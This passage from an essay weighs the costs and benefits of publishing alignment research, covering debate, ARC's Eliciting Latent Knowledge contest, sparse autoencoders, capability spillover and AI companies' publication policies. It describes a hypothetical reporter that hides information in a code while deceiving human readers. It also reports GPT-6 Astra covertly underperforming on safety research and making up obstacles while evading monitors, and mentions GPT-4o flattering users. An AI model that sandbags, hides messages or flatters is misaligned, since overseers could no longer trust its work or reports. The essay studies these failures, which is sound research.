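Later work has partly repaired the method. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gave rules under which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even if the dishonest one can use vastly more. The rules apply to questions that people could in principle settle by a step-by-step procedure, provided the honest debater can carry it out. They don't help when an AI system reaches an answer in a way it can't break into such steps.

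*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, published by the same three authors in 2025, addressed that harder case. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. Roughly, if an argument has a thousand independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99.5% chance of being right, the whole argument has less than a 1% chance of being right. A prover that can't locate its own mistake can't easily show that any single estimate is wrong. The guarantee holds only if the conclusion isn't sensitive to tiny changes in these probabilities, so an honest prover has to find an argument that meets this condition.

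Insiders discovered the original fault. Christiano co-wrote both the proposal and the criticism, and the experiments took place at OpenAI, where the method had been proposed. Closed review could therefore have found the fault, and essentially did. Publication mattered more for the repair. Irving had moved to Google DeepMind by 2023 and could work on the problem there with people who had never been at OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept debate secret, he would probably have had to stop working on it when he left.

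### A contest to find honest answers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu) in December 2021. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might make the cameras show the diamond in place after it is gone. The system may have information about the trick, since it had to predict the effects of everything that happened in the vault. ARC wanted a way to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers people's questions, to report the information the system has.

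The obvious way to train the reporter is to reward correct answers to questions where people already know the truth. A reporter could do equally well by translating what the system knows into plain language or by working out what a person watching the cameras would believe and saying that. These strategies give different answers only when people are mistaken, and in those cases people can't tell which answer to reward.

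The hypothetical researcher has this problem because her checker can't tell a model that reports honestly from one that reports whatever the checker would accept. Anyone who had read ARC's report would probably point this out, so her reviewers are less likely to all miss it.

At ARC, one researcher would suggest a training method, and another would try to describe a situation in which the method would produce the wrong reporter. The situation didn't have to be likely, because ARC wanted a method that would work even in bad cases. In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to join in and offered prizes. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000.

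One idea was to reward the reporter for helping a second AI system that couldn't see what the first one knew. A reporter that only repeated human beliefs would leave out the theft, so it should be less useful to the second system than an honest one. The counterexample is a reporter that gives people the answers they expect but words them so that the second system can decode the rest. It would be as useful as an honest reporter while still deceiving everyone who read its answers in the ordinary way.

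No entry solved the whole problem. ARC's staff judged the proposals, and it took them weeks to find flaws in ideas like this one, so a small closed group could have found the counterexample just as quickly. The contest mainly supplied more ideas to test. It also gave people a reason to take part, which ordinary publication often doesn't. ARC spent an average of about $1,400 per proposal, not counting staff time spent reading them.

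### Sparse autoencoders

Debate and ARC's report began as theory, whereas people could test sparse autoencoders on real models from the start. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers. One number rarely stands for one idea, because the network has more ideas to represent than numbers to represent them with. A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle them. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and describes each list of numbers x as a combination of a few of them:

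x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training rewards an accurate match but penalises the total size of the weights f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, so nearly all of them are zero for any one input. Ideally, each pattern then stands for something a person can recognise, such as a place or a kind of dishonesty.

After Conjecture's early report, Cunningham et al. and a team at Anthropic each published encouraging results on small language models in autumn 2023. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of patterns from one of its commercial models. Many interpretability researchers took up the method, hoping to read a model's intentions directly.

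In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to recognise harmful requests from users. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the network's activations, did better, particularly on kinds of request that had not appeared in training. The team had improved sparse autoencoders and released a large public collection of them the year before, but it now made further work on them a lower priority.

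Other groups had found related problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler classifiers on 113 datasets, including ones with few or mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage. Two of its authors also belonged to DeepMind's team. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. An automated test rated the resulting patterns about as easy to interpret as those from trained networks, so a good score on that test was poor evidence that a pattern showed what a network had learned.

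Supporters replied that these comparisons tested the method on the wrong task. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that simpler tools win when researchers already know what they want to detect, but that sparse autoencoders can still help when nobody knows what to look for. In Anthropic's 2025 search for a hidden objective, for example, one of the successful teams used them. The negative results led supporters to make narrower claims for the method, but there was no general agreement that it had failed.

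A private team could easily have compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, but a group that has spent a year on a method may not want to see a simpler one beat it. DeepMind's researchers made the comparison anyway. The control with random networks is a better example of what a closed group might have missed, because it cast doubt on the measure supporters had been using to judge success.

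### Comparing the private and public cases

| Published idea | Fault | Who reported it | Time after publication | Would closed review have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Neither side may be able to locate the mistake in a long argument | Two researchers at the company that proposed it, one of them an original author | About 2½ years | Yes, experiments inside the company revealed it |
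| Rewarding a reporter for helping a second AI | The reporter can hide information in a code | The staff of ARC, who ran the contest | Weeks | Yes, the same people would have judged it |
| Sparse autoencoders | Simpler methods do better on several practical tasks | Developers of the method and several outside groups | About 1½ years after the first encouraging results on language models | Probably, but with less evidence and perhaps without the random control |

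People close to the original work found most of the faults in these cases, so the cases give little support to the idea that the public finds faults which experts working privately would miss. Publication was not obviously faster either, since finding the fault in debate took about as long as MIRI's leaders took to lose hope in their private project. Publication made a clearer difference afterwards, because other people could read about the faults in debate and sparse autoencoders and then repair the methods or limit what they used them for, which nobody outside MIRI can do with the 2017 research.

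The comparison is also biased in favour of publication. Well-known organisations backed all three public ideas, which gave capable people a reason to examine them. Most published proposals get far less attention, and a fault in one may go unnoticed for as long as a fault in a private one. Most private cases are also missing from the comparison, as they are for secret ciphers. MIRI announced its failure, but another group could drop a bad idea, or correct it quickly in closed review, without telling anyone.

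MIRI's goal was also unusually ambitious. Looking for an alternative to the standard method of training neural networks is more likely to fail than adding a debate to existing training, regardless of who reviews the work.

Whether outside review would have saved MIRI's project depends on which of Soares's explanations is right. If his team carried out a good plan badly, outside engineers might have noticed and helped. If the problem was too hard, reviewers could at most have persuaded MIRI to stop sooner. If the theory was wrong, reviewers might have found the mistake, but only if they understood the theory. In MIRI's experience, even people who had read its papers often misunderstood what it was trying to do.

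MIRI could still narrow these possibilities by publishing an account of what it tried. The original reasons for secrecy are weaker now, since the project is no longer its leaders' main work and writing it up would not distract them from it. The remaining danger is that a theory that failed as a basis for alignment may contain something useful for capabilities. MIRI could show a draft to a few outsiders first and leave out any part that worried them. Even a short description of which approaches failed, and why, would save time for anyone considering them.

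The researcher with the honesty method can use ARC's report, the criticism of debate and the results on sparse autoencoders to look for faults in her own work without telling anyone about it. She can do this only because other researchers made their failures public.

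## Whether published alignment research has sped up AI capabilities

Anyone can read the published work on debate and sparse autoencoders, including people who only want a more powerful model. By 2026, two other pieces of alignment research had clearly influenced capabilities: a study of how language models continue patterns in a text, and a method for training models on human judgements. Both are documented well enough to allow a rough estimate of the effect.

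### Ways to trace spillover

Citations are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can mislead. For example, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) credits associative recall, a standard memory test for language models, to a 2016 paper on neural networks. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) credits it to a 2022 paper from Anthropic's interpretability researchers. Someone who relied on the later citation would think that alignment research had produced a test that already existed.

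The people who built a system can say what they took from earlier work. Hobbhahn and Chan found two capabilities papers that cited Anthropic's 2022 paper as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this. But acknowledgements can overstate the influence of earlier work, and interpretability researchers like to show that their field is useful. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers people who think interpretability has produced no improvements to AI models by listing several, but doesn't estimate how much interpretability contributed to any of them.

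An alignment idea that no important AI system uses has probably not sped up capabilities much. It is easiest to check whether an idea is used in open models, because the companies with the strongest closed models reveal little about how they build them.

The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened if the alignment work had not been published. The best evidence is whether people who hadn't read it were already close to the same idea.

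### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, and a mechanism called attention compares each token with all the earlier ones and copies information from those that match. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which do this differently.

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied one kind of attention head, the induction head, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If a story mentions "Professor Okafor" and the word "Professor" appears again a page later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor". It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Professor". The induction head matches the new "Professor" with that information and copies "Okafor".

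Olsson and colleagues thought that induction heads might explain most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning by subtracting the model's average error on the 50th token from its average error on the 500th. It improved sharply at the point in training when induction heads abruptly formed. When the researchers changed the model's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that removing the heads from small models with only attention layers impairs in-context learning, but that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

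The research had a safety purpose, because in-context learning makes it harder to predict what a model will do after reading a long text. It described existing models and did not offer a way to improve them.

### From induction heads to H3

Attention is expensive for long texts, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model avoids this by keeping a memory of fixed size, x, and updating it with each new input u to produce an output y:

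xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Training adjusts A, B, C and D. The computation required grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

Fu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, used two small tests to find out why. In the induction test, a model receives a special symbol followed by a letter, then many other letters, then the special symbol again, and has to give the letter that first followed it. In associative recall, it receives pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". The existing state space models, S4D and GSS, did badly, so they designed a new layer, H3, to pass both.

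H3 handles the pair "a 3" roughly as follows. A short-term memory holds the previous token. When "3" arrives, a multiplication stores it in a longer-lasting memory only if the previous token was "a". A second multiplication outputs the "3" only when "a" appears again. This resembles the two heads Anthropic had described, one recording what came before and the other retrieving what came next.

The table gives accuracy on the two tests and perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

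| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | Not reported |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | Already uses attention throughout |

Without attention, H3 closed almost 90% of the gap between GSS and the transformer. This is good evidence that the tests had identified a real weakness. But the version that beat the transformer had two attention layers, and the older GSS design did almost as well with those layers. So most of that success didn't depend on the new layer. The same paper also introduced a faster way of running state space models on graphics chips, which was unrelated to induction heads.

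### Deciding what to publish after H3

H3 worried some alignment researchers, and Chan later recalled that it was one reason he and Hobbhahn wrote about whether to publish interpretability research. They gave some guidance on which ideas authors should first show only to trusted readers. They considered basic insights into how networks work the most dangerous, because these can lead to new designs or training methods. Tools that only detect something inside a model carry less risk, and one more example of a known mechanism carries very little. By these criteria, Anthropic's paper was among the riskier kinds.

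Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that a few findings cause most of the benefit or harm. An author who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about whether publishing a major one would be safe. They told beginners not to worry much, since a first project is unlikely to produce a dangerous discovery, and advised anyone unsure to ask a more senior researcher.

Some people argued that interpretability would gain more from publication than capabilities research would, because it is a much smaller field. Others compared interpretability tools to programming libraries, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults. On this view, it would be worth having more powerful AI six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models. A critic of publication admired Anthropic's research on transformers but thought publishing it had been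 harmful. He would have preferred to attract researchers through invitation-only workshops, arguing that capabilities researchers find improvements more easily than alignment researchers find explanations. Another contributor suggested that if a result is too dangerous to publish, it may be better not to do the research at all.

In 2023 Wache discussed the example in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. She thought that H3 and a successor, Hyena, would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, and that designs of this type were unlikely to become the state of the art. But they made her take the danger of publishing interpretability research more seriously, because they showed it was not just theoretical.

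Chan replied that earlier capabilities papers had also credited interpretability, but that as far as he knew, none of their improvements had lasted as models grew. He didn't find this entirely reassuring, because if only one advance in many lasts, a long run of failures is little evidence of how much harm the next success could do. Another person replied that researchers had used interpretability to improve capabilities more often than to improve alignment. This person blamed broad studies of how transformers work and recommended studying models' values specifically.

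### What became of the architecture

At first Wache's forecast looked right. *Zoology* (2023) compared 17 models and found that designs similar to H3 and Hyena predicted text less well than models with attention. About 82% of the gap came from failures of associative recall, the ability to recall something mentioned earlier in the text. On this ability, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a model of one of the newer designs with 1.4 billion. H3 had passed a simple test of associative recall, but it did not match attention's recall on real text.

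Earlier state space models updated their memory by the same rule for every token. Gu and Dao (2023) changed this in *Mamba* by making parts of the rule depend on the current token, so the model can store a name and ignore a filler word. They built partly on the design of H3, and wrote that tests including the induction test had guided their intuition. Their model with three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

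In March 2024 Chan wrote that this line of work was the strongest argument that interpretability had real effects on capabilities. His earlier argument that such advances were very unlikely to improve leading models now seemed "substantially weaker", he wrote. He still thought interpretability deserved only a small share of the credit, because researchers had long studied how models do on toy problems and Gu and Dao had not used Anthropic's measure of induction.

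Later designs combined Mamba's approach with another one. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced a layer, Gated DeltaNet, that stores information in a table of numbers S, where each value v has a key k for finding it again. The layer updates the table with this formula:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Suppose that α and β are both 1 and that k has length 1. Looking up the key just after the update then gives

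Sₜkₜ = Sₜ₋₁(kₜ − kₜ) + vₜ = vₜ

The new value has completely replaced the old one under that key. A smaller β replaces only part of the old value, and a smaller α makes the whole table fade. This is a direct way to do associative recall with a fixed amount of memory.

Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, extended this layer into Kimi Delta Attention and reported that a model combining it with some full attention outperformed one using only full attention. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then used Kimi Delta Attention in one of the largest open models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that this model has 2.8 trillion parameters and performed nearly as well as the best closed models of July 2026. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, three of every four attention layers in the model use Kimi Delta Attention. Wache's forecast was therefore too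 confident, at least for open models.

Even so, Kimi K3 might have been built without the research on induction heads, which Moonshot AI's announcement does not mention. The designers also had other sources at nearly every step. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) traces more efficient forms of attention back to 2020, two years before Anthropic's paper. The rule for replacing old values goes back to an engineering method from 1960. *Mamba-3 Part 1* credits its three main changes to classical control theory and earlier research on state space models. The most lasting part of the H3 paper may be its combination of a few attention layers with more efficient layers. This is now the usual remedy for poor recall, and it is the part of the paper that depended least on the H3 layer.

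#### A rough estimate of the effect

Moonshot AI reported that all the changes in Kimi K3 together made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. Suppose Kimi Delta Attention supplied half of this gain, meaning that two such improvements would multiply to 2.5. It would then have made training √2.5, or about 1.58, times as efficient. If Anthropic's paper deserves a tenth of the credit for that, it contributed a factor of 1.58⁰·¹, an improvement of about 5%.

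The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a 5% improvement equals about two weeks of progress. If Anthropic's paper deserved all the credit for the layer, its contribution would equal a little over five months. Both shares are guesses, and other researchers would probably soon have noticed that state space models had poor recall, which should make the result lower still. An effect of days or weeks is more plausible than one of months.

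### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The larger case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned from many of these choices to predict what people would prefer. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

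If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), a common formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a lead of two points raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 88%. Developers adjust the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices, then train the main model to produce answers with high scores.

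By 2022 OpenAI had used the method to train language models to follow written instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. For the largest model, this training took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 itself. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, which it released that November.

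This gave the models little new knowledge. It made them follow people's requests using what they had already learned, which is alignment in the ordinary sense. But a model that follows instructions is also a much better product, and money from a successful product pays for larger models. This spillover doesn't show up in citations or in comparisons of model designs.

#### Christiano's assessment and his critics

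In January 2023 Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He had expected simple human feedback to fail once people could no longer judge a system's actions, but thought researchers needed a working version before they could test harder methods, such as debate. He also said that progress on RLHF was not automatically progress on alignment.

Christiano thought faster capabilities had done little harm. He argued that companies could have got nearly the same result by training models to imitate good answers, and that other people would certainly have developed training with human feedback by the time it became more important. He added that holding the technique back could lead people to underestimate what AI could do, so that progress would be slower for a while and then more sudden. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was designed for conversation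 and easy to try, and because most people had not noticed how much language models had already improved.

His critics replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between companies and brought billions of dollars into AI. They doubted that a less reliable and more offensive chatbot would have done the same. Even a modest improvement could have mattered a great deal if it turned a research demonstration into a product that companies dared to release.

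A 2023 experiment at Meta supports Christiano on imitation. Researchers trained a language model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any human preference data. People judged its answers to be at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65% of comparisons. Against the newer GPT-4, the figure was 43%. This shows that imitation could produce a useful assistant, but the Meta team already had ChatGPT as an example of what people wanted. The critics have a stronger argument about investment, which an early success can affect even if someone else would have achieved it a year later. RLHF probably brought the boom in chatbots forward by some months, though nobody has measured this.

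The case of RLHF is a weaker argument for keeping methods secret than for being careful about which ones to develop. OpenAI had helped to invent RLHF and could have used it in ChatGPT, the product that started the race, without publishing anything. Publication mostly made it easier for other companies to catch up.

#### How the method looks now

RLHF is now a standard part of training chatbots. Companies have added reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics and code, which avoids some of the limits of human judgement but gives models new ways to cheat. The weakness Christiano expected has also appeared in practice, because a model can learn to please the people who rate it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.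 Potts points out that, as far as the public knows, people found and fixed this problem by studying the model's behaviour, without using interpretability.

### When safety scores measure capability

Some of what people call spillover may be capabilities research labeled as alignment research. *Safetywashing* looked for this by giving each chat model a single capability score, a weighted average of its results on ordinary benchmarks that captured most of the differences between models. It then checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark.

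Scores on tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge correlated strongly with capability. Scores on tests of social bias correlated with it much less, and models' knowledge useful for making weapons became more dangerous as the models improved. A team that raises its score on a truthfulness or moral knowledge test may therefore have built a more capable model and described the result as safety. These relationships may also change with model size, as *Lying Is Just a Phase* found for truthfulness.

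Such correlations can't show that publishing alignment research sped up capabilities, because truthfulness scores could rise with capability even if nobody worked on alignment. The correlations are more useful as a reason to compare a single method, such as the honesty method, with conventional training at equal capability.

### How this compares with ordinary capabilities research

Interpretability can now affect training more directly. In 2025 Anthropic described "persona vectors", patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as flattery. Adding such a pattern during training made the model less likely to pick up the trait from bad examples, with little loss on a test of general knowledge. This changed the model's character but did not make it more powerful, though a company could try the same approach with a trait that helps on difficult tasks.

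Potts's other examples include changes that improved image models and helped language models handle longer texts. Many came from people who studied the insides of networks in order to build better models. These show that understanding a network can help to improve it, but they are not examples of alignment research advancing capabilities.

Companies also do far more capabilities research than alignment researchers could contribute by accident, so one paper on induction heads is a small influence. *Kimi Linear* alone has 59 authors. Moonshot AI credits Kimi K3's greater efficiency to its new attention layer, but also to a new way of connecting layers, a design that activates only a small part of the model at a time, and better data and training recipes. An early version of the model also did most of the optimisation of the low-level code that runs on its chips.

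People disagree about whether many small influences add up to a large one. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's advice, one person guessed that field-wide publication rules could change the speed of capabilities research by about 10%. Another agreed the rules could have a substantial effect but thought they would slow interpretability research too much to be worthwhile. Neither had measurements to support their views, and the two cases here are too different to average.

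Evidence that a paper has sped up capabilities may take years to appear. Four years passed between Anthropic's paper and Kimi K3, and five between the backflipping robot and ChatGPT, so a year without visible spillover would have been no reason to call either one harmless. The honesty method is more like RLHF than like induction heads, because it is a complete training method with a measured benefit. If it works on large models, a company could adopt it in its next training run, without the years of further invention that separated induction heads from Kimi K3.

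## What AI companies publish, withhold and show to chosen reviewers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many of the people who study alignment, and they own the models that outsiders would most like to test their ideas on. If the honesty method works on large models, one of these companies may find out first, and it would then decide who else to tell.

### How OpenAI became less open

When OpenAI started in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, but some of its founders already expected this to change. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in a January 2016 email that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI released the email eight years later during a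 dispute with Elon Musk.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing". It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's policy director, gave Congress the new charter along with testimony that recommended ways for the United States to lead AI development. In the same year, OpenAI removed a sentence from its mission statement about wanting to openly share its "plans and capabilities along the way", as the programmer Simon Willison found by comparing versions of the statement.

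OpenAI first withheld a major model, GPT-2, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the language model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, training data and training code. It then released larger versions in stages.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | Other events |
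|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI published the paper |
| May | 355 million | |
| August | 774 million | Two recent graduates of Brown University released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far |

The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave text from the 355-million-parameter version an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10. The next version scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so most of the increase came before the last stage. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone. The lack of misuse may mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that the delay helped people to prepare. Nobody can tell which, because there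 is no comparable case in which OpenAI released everything at once.

The Brown graduates estimated that their copy took about $50,000 worth of computing. They had read OpenAI's paper, so they did not rediscover the method independently, but their copy shows how briefly a company can protect a model after describing how it works. Connor Leahy, who later ran Conjecture, had announced a similar plan in June, when he was a student in Munich. He dropped it after discussing it with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. OpenAI could talk to him only because he had announced the plan in advance, and persuading him did not stop the Brown graduates.

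GPT-2 is an imperfect precedent for an alignment proposal. OpenAI withheld a trained model whose method was largely public, but the researcher's small model is probably harmless, and other people would want her method. Releasing versions in stages also works best when a small version's behavior predicts a larger one's. Smaller versions of GPT-2 roughly predicted how convincing the larger ones' text would be, but a small model's honesty may not predict a larger model's honesty.

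By the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI was also withholding how it built its models. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, design, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge at the time that competition was the more important reason, though he expected that to change.

### Current policies on alignment research

In 2026 OpenAI published new principles. Its 2018 charter had mentioned artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, twelve times. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the new document mentions it twice and puts more weight on releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each one. *Their principles*, a critique by caput, points out that OpenAI also dropped its promise to stop competing with, and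 start helping, a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence. OpenAI now promises to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. This commits the company to explaining those changes, but not to publishing any particular research. It still publishes alignment research, including on a separate blog.

Anthropic made a clearer distinction in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It generally doesn't publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress in capabilities. It counts work that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research, and puts new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless in a separate category, "alignment capabilities". The honesty method fits both categories. Anthropic publishes a lot of alignment research, including early findings, but this distinction doesn't settle whether it would publish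 a result that combined the two.

Google DeepMind publishes hundreds of papers a year, but it has made publication harder. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had interviewed current and former researchers, reported that the company was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Authors often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile act.

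DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its new policies still let its teams publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws, and said it published them after giving the affected company time to fix them. The team that got ChatGPT to print its training data in 2023 included DeepMind researchers and followed this procedure, though that was before the Financial Times reported the stricter rules. The day after the newspaper's story, DeepMind released a long paper on its plans for making advanced AI safe. It evidently still publishes alignment research, but does not seem to exempt it from internal vetting.

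| Company | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Has left out major details since GPT-4 | Said in 2018 that sharing it would become more important, and still publishes it |
| Anthropic | Generally does not publish it, so as not to speed up progress | Publishes much of it, including early findings |
| Google DeepMind | Delays "strategic" papers by six months, according to the Financial Times | Publishes it, apparently subject to the same vetting |

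All three companies are therefore more open about alignment research than about capabilities research. But they decide for themselves which category each result belongs in, and few outsiders see the borderline cases.

### Withholding for safety and withholding for advantage

A company would keep a faster training method private whether it feared speeding up dangerous AI or wanted to stay ahead of rivals. To tell which motive is at work, outsiders have to look for cases where the two would lead to different decisions.

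The length of a delay can suggest why a company withheld research. A fixed six-month embargo suits a commercial motive, because a company's lead fades as rivals catch up, but there is no reason to expect the danger of a faster training method to disappear after six months. The content of a blocked paper can also suggest the motive. If DeepMind did block a comparison in which Gemini looked less safe than its rivals, information hazards are an unlikely reason, because such a comparison would hardly help anyone build a more powerful system. It would embarrass the company, and could have helped customers and other researchers.

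The company's own use of the idea may be more informative. If it feared faster progress in general, it would hesitate to use the faster method in its own next model. A company that uses the method while keeping it from everyone else gains an advantage, whatever its reasons. But it may sincerely believe that the world is safer with it in the lead, which makes concern for safety almost impossible to separate from the desire for an advantage, perhaps even for the people who hold that belief.

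Outsiders can therefore sometimes show that a company had reasons for secrecy other than safety, but they can rarely confirm that safety was one of its reasons. The best evidence comes from statements by insiders, such as Sutskever's remark about GPT-4, but insiders seldom have an incentive to make them.

### Reports that embarrass their publisher

Companies also publish results that make their products look worse. On 4 November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling anyone. Staff had noticed the model giving up on solutions that worked and making up obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, and it completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research and 16% when they were presented as capabilities research. An earlier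 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

The model's work tended to be weaker when the task raised ethical doubts. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many of these. Instead, the model appeared to cooperate. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitors missed most of the behaviour.

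This matters to an author who hopes to replace human reviewers with a private panel of AI systems. The best AI reviewer in Litvak's test found 71% of planted errors. If its detection rate fell in the same proportion as GPT-6 Astra's output, it would find only 44%. If it then found no flaw in a method that had a 90% chance of being flawed, that chance would fall only to 83%, instead of 72%. The author would not know which figure to use, because a deliberately poor review can look the same as a sincere one that found nothing. OpenAI measured the effect on coding, not reviewing, so its size might be quite different. An author could check for the effect by planting an error in her paper and presenting it once as safety research and once as ordinary engineering.

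OpenAI had published another awkward result that summer in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

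Such reports are more credible than good news, since a company has little reason to invent evidence against its own product. They are weaker evidence of how open the company is in general, because outsiders can't tell whether a company that publishes five serious problems found only five or found twenty. Reporting a problem can also benefit a company commercially, particularly when it announces a remedy at the same time. The November report is the more convincing of the two in this respect, because OpenAI admitted that it had not found the cause and that its monitors had performed badly.

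### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model before anyone had read them all. They contained full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematics problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) quotes mathematicians advising the company, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

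The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI倒了一座“屎山”，数学家正捏着鼻子在里面淘金* (2026) reports that a plus sign in place of a minus had kept two terms from cancelling, and that OpenAI repaired another 14 manuscripts the same day.

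It is not clear who found the error. Huxiu describes the mistake without saying who found it, and Retraction Watch traces the withdrawal to OpenAI's own announcement. An outside reader may have noticed it, or OpenAI's staff or model may have found it by continuing to check after the release. The error came to light within a day of publication, but the timing alone does not establish that public review was the reason.

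An earlier dispute is better evidence that outsiders correct OpenAI's work. In August 2026 mathematicians found that the company had used other people's ideas in some of its results without crediting them. OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). People who knew the earlier work were best placed to notice the missing credit, and OpenAI might not have thought of asking them.

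#### What a computer could check

Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results had a complete check of this kind by 10 October. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third when the results were released. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no such check.

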